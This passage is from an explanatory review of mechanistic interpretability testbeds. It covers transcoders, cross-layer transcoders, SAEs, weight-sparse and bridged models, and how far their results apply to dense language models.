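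Researchers can also avoid transcoders. *ADAG* (2026) builds attribution graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, keeping those that contribute most to the output, then groups them and writes descriptions automatically. On the Boolean network, such a graph would include the layer-1 neuron and its inputs from layer 0, because every node is a real part of the network. The contributions are still estimates, because the method treats nonlinear functions as fixed. Using neurons removes one source of unfaithfulness, but it makes graphs of language models harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues found that both CLTs and per-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on interpretability for a given reconstruction error.

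## Whether results carry over to dense models

Lange and colleagues found that a CLT skipped a step in a network of five neurons. They then looked for the same failure in Gemma 2, because a network that small can be understood without an attribution graph. Every other testbed result needs a similar follow-up before it can be applied to dense models. Researchers can examine how interpretable-by-design and dense models differ, train models that connect the two kinds, and look for behaviour that both share. They can't compare circuits, because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

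### Differences that matter to a tool

Of the differences between these models and dense ones, superposition probably affects the most tools. Compiled, semi-synthetic and weight-sparse models have little of it, which makes any method that treats a head or a neuron as a unit, such as ACDC or a learned mask, look better than it would on a dense model. The same is true of methods that read connections from weights. If feature A writes along (1, 0) and feature B reads along (0.6, 0.8), A has a connection of strength 0.6 to B whether or not the connection is useful. Accidental connections like this are called interference weights, and weight-sparse models avoid them.

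*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes an interference weight in a trained transformer. The researchers trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP, and calculated the roughly 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model can finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model outweigh this connection, so it does little damage.

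Harmful connections turned up at every strength, so keeping only the strongest would not remove them. Ranking connections by their effect on the model's predictions worked better, and removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01. A tool that lists the largest weights could therefore do well on a compiled model, where nearly every nonzero connection has a purpose, and badly on this one.

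Individual weights also matter more in sparse models. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed one weight at a time, a sizeable group of weights in the sparse models each changed the loss by at least 0.0001, while hardly any in the dense models did. Circuits are easier to find with ACDC when effects are concentrated like this.

Tests on small models can miss errors that grow with depth. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) cites evidence that integrated gradients, the averaging step in EAP-IG, becomes noisy in deep models. EAP-IG's good results on the shallow InterpBench models may therefore overstate how well it works on deeper ones. A deeper model also has more steps that a CLT could skip. The Boolean network had one, while a model with 36 layers could have dozens.

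A testbed also makes it easier to choose a dictionary's size, because researchers know how many features there should be, which nobody knows for a large language model.

The training data mostly makes automatic labelling look better than it is. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons in their story model specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, and that the model lacks abstract reasoning and world knowledge. A label such as "loud noises" is easy to write and check. Gao and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive Python code and another 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary code, all written by language models. Repetition may put transcoders at a disadvantage, though, since Olah's experiment suggests that they memorise inputs that occur often.

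Circuit discovery is easier on simple tasks. When a model only has to choose between two tokens, the difference between their scores measures the whole behaviour, but there is no such metric for writing a correct function. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if their method works, and they accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

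The existing tests cover attention least well. The hand-built networks used to test transcoders and CLTs have no attention, so they can't expose the main known gap in attribution graphs. The Sparse Transformer is sparse only in its MLPs. Weight-sparse models have sparse attention, but the head in the string-closing circuit is unusually simple. When Gao and colleagues replaced its query with a constant on all the training text, the loss rose by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A method that explains this head perfectly could still fail to explain one that matches "Aunt" with an earlier "Aunt".

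### When a failure is informative

Several researchers defend easy testbeds on the grounds that a failure is more informative than a pass. The argument depends on a tool that works on dense models being almost certain to pass. Suppose someone thinks a tool is equally likely to work or not to work on dense models. The table uses made-up probabilities to show how a test result should change that opinion:

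| Testbed | Chance that a working tool passes | Chance that a useless tool passes | Chance that the tool works, after a pass | Chance that the tool works, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, and suited to the tool | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Easy, but unsuited to the tool | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hard | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

In the first row, a pass barely changes the odds and a failure changes them a lot, as the argument requires. In the second row, neither result changes them much. In the third row, a pass changes the odds more than a failure does, which is the reverse of the argument. This row might describe *SynthSAEBench* if its settings are harsher than those of a language model.

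An SAE tested on a layer without superposition belongs in the second row. Suppose the layer has two neurons that stand for different things and sometimes fire together, and someone trains a three-feature SAE on it. Two features, one along each neuron, already reconstruct everything, so the third is spare. With a sparsity weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, using the third feature for the combination (1, 1) lowers the training loss by about 0.06 each time both neurons fire, because one feature with an activation of 1.41 replaces two with an activation of 1. The SAE therefore learns a feature that the layer doesn't have.

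In a dense layer with more features than the SAE has room for, the SAE's third feature could represent a feature it would otherwise miss. This would lower the loss by about 0.9 each time the missed feature appeared with strength 1. The SAE would represent the combination instead only if the combination were about 15 times as common as the missed feature. The SAE failed on the easy layer because it had spare capacity, which it may not have on a dense layer.

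This excuse doesn't apply to the SAE's poor match on the Sparse Transformer, because that layer does have superposition and the SAE had no spare features. Anyone who dismisses that result has to argue that neurons are the wrong reference answer or that the layer is unusual in some other way.

The case that a failure will carry over to dense models is more convincing when the tool itself causes the failure. The sparsity penalty that rewards a CLT for skipping steps is the same whichever model the CLT imitates, so Lange and colleagues could expect the same incentive in Gemma 2, although their Boolean network couldn't show how strong its effect would be there. EAP's poor results on InterpBench, however, seem partly due to how the InterpBench models were trained.

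### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to make a sparse model resemble a particular dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an already trained dense model of the same depth, connecting the two with "bridges" before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's using a linear map and a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder $g_i$ maps back linearly. A bridge is therefore much like an SAE whose features are the channels of a working model.

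Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and the bridges have to minimise three further losses. Let $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ be the dense and sparse residual streams at point $i$. The first loss asks each bridge to translate accurately in both directions:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)$$

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. An accurate translation doesn't guarantee that the later layers will use it in the same way, so the other two losses run a mixture of the models:

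$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(y^d,\,D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

Here $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the remaining layers of the sparse and dense models after point $i$, and $y^d$ is the dense model's normal output. One loss uses the dense model up to point $i$ and the sparse model after it, and the other does the reverse. Both penalise any change in the final prediction. Four layers contain eight blocks, each of which can be sparse or dense, giving 256 mixtures, but training covers only those that switch models once.

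The researchers then used the sparse model to steer the dense one. They pruned the sparse model to find a circuit for a task and chose a channel that seemed to matter and to have a clear meaning. Let $c$ be the channel's activation on the actual prompt and $c'$ its activation on a prompt with the opposite answer. At each token, they added

$$\alpha\,(c'-c)\,g$$

to the dense model's activations, where $g$ is the vector that the bridge assigns to the channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

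In the first experiment, the channel was positive for one kind of quotation mark and negative for the other, much like the classifier in the string-closing circuit. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. Steering the channel towards its single-quote value sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

The second experiment used a line of code ending in `return True`, after which the model should start a new line. After `while True`, it should produce a colon. One channel was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. Steering this channel towards its `while True` value made the dense model more likely to produce a colon, though the effect was weaker than with the quotes. Gao and colleagues describe this as partly editing the dense model's record of how the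 line began.

These results are promising, but two hand-picked channels are very little evidence, and the researchers call the work preliminary. Training rewarded the sparse model for producing states the dense layers could use, so some change to those states was bound to affect the dense output. It is more impressive that a single channel, chosen for its meaning in the sparse model, had the expected effect.

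Bridges also don't constrain how each block computes its output. Suppose the dense MLP computes XOR by counting, while the sparse MLP takes differences. Their inputs and outputs are equivalent, so all three bridge losses could be zero. The sparse circuit would then misdescribe how the dense MLP works, for the same reason that a transcoder with no reconstruction error can be wrong. A bridged model could still be a useful reference for what the dense model represents between blocks, but its account of the computation within a block would need to be tested as carefully as any other explanation.

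### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a dense layer to imitate a known sparse one. The teacher was the Sparse Transformer's middle MLP, which has 8,192 neurons. The student was an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. They trained it for 50,000 steps solely to match the teacher's outputs.

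The student's normalised error was 0.078. The researchers call this a faithful approximation, but it is about twice the SAE's error on the same layer and nearly eight times the transcoder's.

To see where the student stored each teacher neuron, they averaged every student neuron's activation over the inputs on which that teacher neuron fired. They then scaled these averages to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical teacher neuron. In the other direction, a typical student neuron drew 80% of its total from about 150 teacher neurons. One student neuron, for example, combined four that had nothing obvious in common:

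- body parts after the word "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

The figure of 150 links per student neuron follows largely from the figure of 20 links per teacher neuron. If each of 8,192 teacher neurons has links to 20 student neurons, there are 163,840 links, or 160 for each of the 1,024 student neurons. The main finding is that each teacher neuron links to only about 2% of the student's neurons, which a random baseline did not reproduce.

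Teacher neurons that often fired together also had more similar traces in the student. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the student's neurons absorb features that occur together, as SAE features sometimes do. But the measurement method would produce some of this similarity by itself, because two teacher neurons that always fired on the same inputs would have identical traces wherever the student stored them.

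The last test looked at weights. For each student neuron $j$, the researchers predicted a weight vector by averaging those of the teacher neurons:

$$\hat w_j=\sum_i b(t_i\mid s_j)\,w_i$$

where $b(t_i\mid s_j)$ is teacher neuron $i$'s share of student neuron $j$. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student's real weights, compared with about 0.15 after shuffling. This held for both the input and the output weights.

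A similarity of 0.60 is far from chance, but it accounts for only 36% of a weight vector's squared length. Korznikov and colleagues claim more than this when they call a student neuron a linear combination of the features it encodes. In one sense their claim is trivially true, because some combination of 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions can almost certainly produce any vector. Their test is still meaningful because it takes the shares from activations rather than fitting them to the weights.

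### Does the student have a reference answer?

A dense layer with real superposition and a known origin seems well suited to testing an SAE. Researchers could train an SAE on the student's 1,024 activations and check whether it finds the teacher's 8,192 neurons. Training it on the student's outputs would add much less, because they are close to the teacher's outputs, which the earlier SAE already received.

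The known answer describes the teacher, but the student may compute its outputs differently, because training compared only the two layers' outputs. The student may also have dropped some of the teacher's neurons, since one that rarely fires contributes little to the average error. An SAE that failed to find a dropped neuron would lose points even though it was right about the student. A transcoder that returned all the teacher's neurons would get a perfect score, even if the student computed its outputs quite differently.

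The reference answer seems usable for some questions if researchers first check which teacher neurons carried over to the student. They could push the input along one neuron's input vector and see whether the student's output moves as the teacher's does. Neurons that passed would be a fair standard for what the student responds to and what it outputs. Identifying which parts of the student produce this behavior would take further steps, perhaps training on swapped activations as in SIIT. Where the student sits in the original language model also matters, because its error of 0.078 could have a large or small effect on later layers.

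### Signs that the two kinds of model work alike

The best evidence of a shared mechanism comes from a mistake. One of the tasks that Gao and colleagues studied is closing a Python list with one bracket if it is flat or two if it is nested. Their sparse model does this in three steps:

1. The embedding marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far and stores the result as the depth of the list.
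3. A second head checks whether the depth is above a threshold, and if so favours two closing brackets.

Averaging is a poor way to count. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which could fall below the threshold. If the model relies on this circuit, it should therefore treat a very long nested list as flat. Stray opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should also make it close the list with two brackets.

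Both attacks worked on the sparse model. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which the researchers hadn't built to use this circuit.

This is better evidence than a match on ordinary prompts, because nobody would have guessed the weakness from the task alone, but it doesn't prove that the dense models take an average. They might fail on long lists because such lists are rare in the training data, or because the models lose track of a distant bracket. Gao and colleagues report the dense-model result only for long lists. Stray brackets in a comment would be a more specific test, since rarity and distance don't obviously predict that mistake.

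Tokens on which a sparse model had high loss also tended to have high loss in a dense model, and the correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. This is as much agreement as one could hope for, but it concerns only the models' outputs. Two models can have high loss on the same tokens because the text itself is unpredictable there.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports a more direct comparison, with less encouraging results. The researchers ranked GPT-2's attention heads by importance on the IOI task and on completing a range of years, before and after training that made its attention sparse. The most important heads overlapped only to a limited extent, as did individual attention links, though the links overlapped reliably more than by chance. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, because they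 wanted training to reorganise the computation into something simpler. But it is worrying for anyone who hopes to learn about the original GPT-2 from the sparse version. There is less reason to expect the same circuits in a model that is sparse from the start, because it doesn't begin with the dense model's weights, as this one did.

### Dense models may be sparser than they look

The gap between testbeds and dense models would be smaller if dense neurons were better units of analysis than most researchers assume. Arora and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where a verb must agree with its subject. They ranked neurons by importance, kept the highest-ranked, and replaced the rest with their average activations.

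Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. A better ranking method closed most of the remaining gap. It treats each nonlinear step as fixed at its value on the current input, much as an attribution graph does, and needs one backward pass where integrated gradients needed ten. With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons did at least as well as an SAE circuit of the same size. It preserved the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing it destroyed the behaviour almost completely.

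Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic's researchers had found the same groups with a CLT in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state.

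If these circuits are right, a testbed whose reference answer consists of neurons is less artificial than it seems. But they were tested by replacing every neuron outside the circuit with its average, and Drori found this kind of test unreliable. One commenter on Drori's post suspects, without having checked, that the recent work on neurons has the same problem. The problem may be smaller here, because Drori's pruning searched for combinations that kept the loss low, while Arora and colleagues ranked each neuron separately, which gives less opportunity to exploit errors that cancel. Drori makes a similar point in favour of attribution graphs and adds that someone should test it. The steering experiments also left the rest of the model in place rather than replacing it with averages.

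*Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise* is the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which found close copies of single neurons in transcoders for dense models. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% of feature activations at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 27 billion. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders from different random seeds on one layer of the 4-billion-parameter model and counted the features that appeared in both:

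| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both runs | Of these, copies of a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as large only roughly doubled the number of features it found reliably. Even the largest transcoder reliably found hardly more features than the layer has neurons, which number 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately.

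The other features look much less trustworthy. The transcoder's slopes had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP's, but nearly all of this came from the copies of neurons. The other features alone scored about 0.05. In transcoders with a TopK gate, many of these features had also stayed close to their random starting directions.

This supports part of the result on the Sparse Transformer. In both kinds of model, transcoders reliably recover mostly neurons. But every correct feature in the Sparse Transformer is a neuron by definition, so the test couldn't show how a transcoder handles a feature spread over several neurons. Dense models appear to have such features. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and the transcoder combines neurons into cleaner features for the colour. For 76% of the two-word phrases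 tested, transcoders also had a feature that responded to the phrase, while almost no single neuron did. The researchers aren't sure that the model uses all of these features.

Copies of neurons are rare in Gemma's early layers and become common about halfway through the network, so a result from a testbed made of neurons is a better guide to late layers than to early ones.

The same study found some evidence that the problem with CLTs seen in the Boolean network also occurs in language models. In CLTs for two language models, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers call this preliminary. Low resemblance also doesn't necessarily mean a feature is wrong, since a feature can combine several neurons correctly without resembling any one of them.

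Larger models may be becoming more like the testbeds. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, so most neurons are inactive for any given token. Arora and colleagues suggest that such designs favour sparse circuits. In one Gemma model of this type, single neurons matched 20% of the two-word phrases. However, Korznikov and colleagues point out that the active parts of these models still respond to several unrelated things, because their designers chose sparsity to save computation rather than to make the models readable.

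### The cost of a closer match

A more capable testbed would remove some of the differences in scale, data and task difficulty. The main obstacle to building one from weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models to reach a given level of ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. These fast units are inefficient when the weights are scattered among zeros. Training also requires computing updates for the zeros, which adds to the computation.

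Gao and colleagues expect better software to make sparse models more efficient, but they doubt that these models can ever match the efficiency of dense ones, because even a chip designed for them would need extra space for wires to carry each weight to the right place. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" and says the team accepts the drawback of having to train new models in return for clean circuits.

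Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. An interpretable model at that level would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or between $3\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$. The figure would be lower with current methods, because dense models now reach GPT-3's level with less computation. The resulting model would still be far less capable than current ones. Gao and colleagues think it would be worth having if transformers of all sizes learn the same basic circuits, because researchers would then know what to look for in larger ones. So far they have little evidence that transformers do, beyond the token losses and the bracket mistake.

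They also suggest building a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would be cheaper than training one to match everything a frontier model can do. But it would rely on bridges much more heavily than the two steering experiments did, and deception is a much less well-defined task than choosing a quotation mark.

Other kinds of testbed take much less compute to enlarge. Activation-sparse models need only moderately wider MLPs to make up for having few active neurons, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixtures of experts already widen their MLPs by more than that. Bilinear models need only slightly more data. Neither kind has the exact, sparse connections that make weight-sparse models attractive, so a larger version would be a better test of tools for finding features than of tools for finding circuits.
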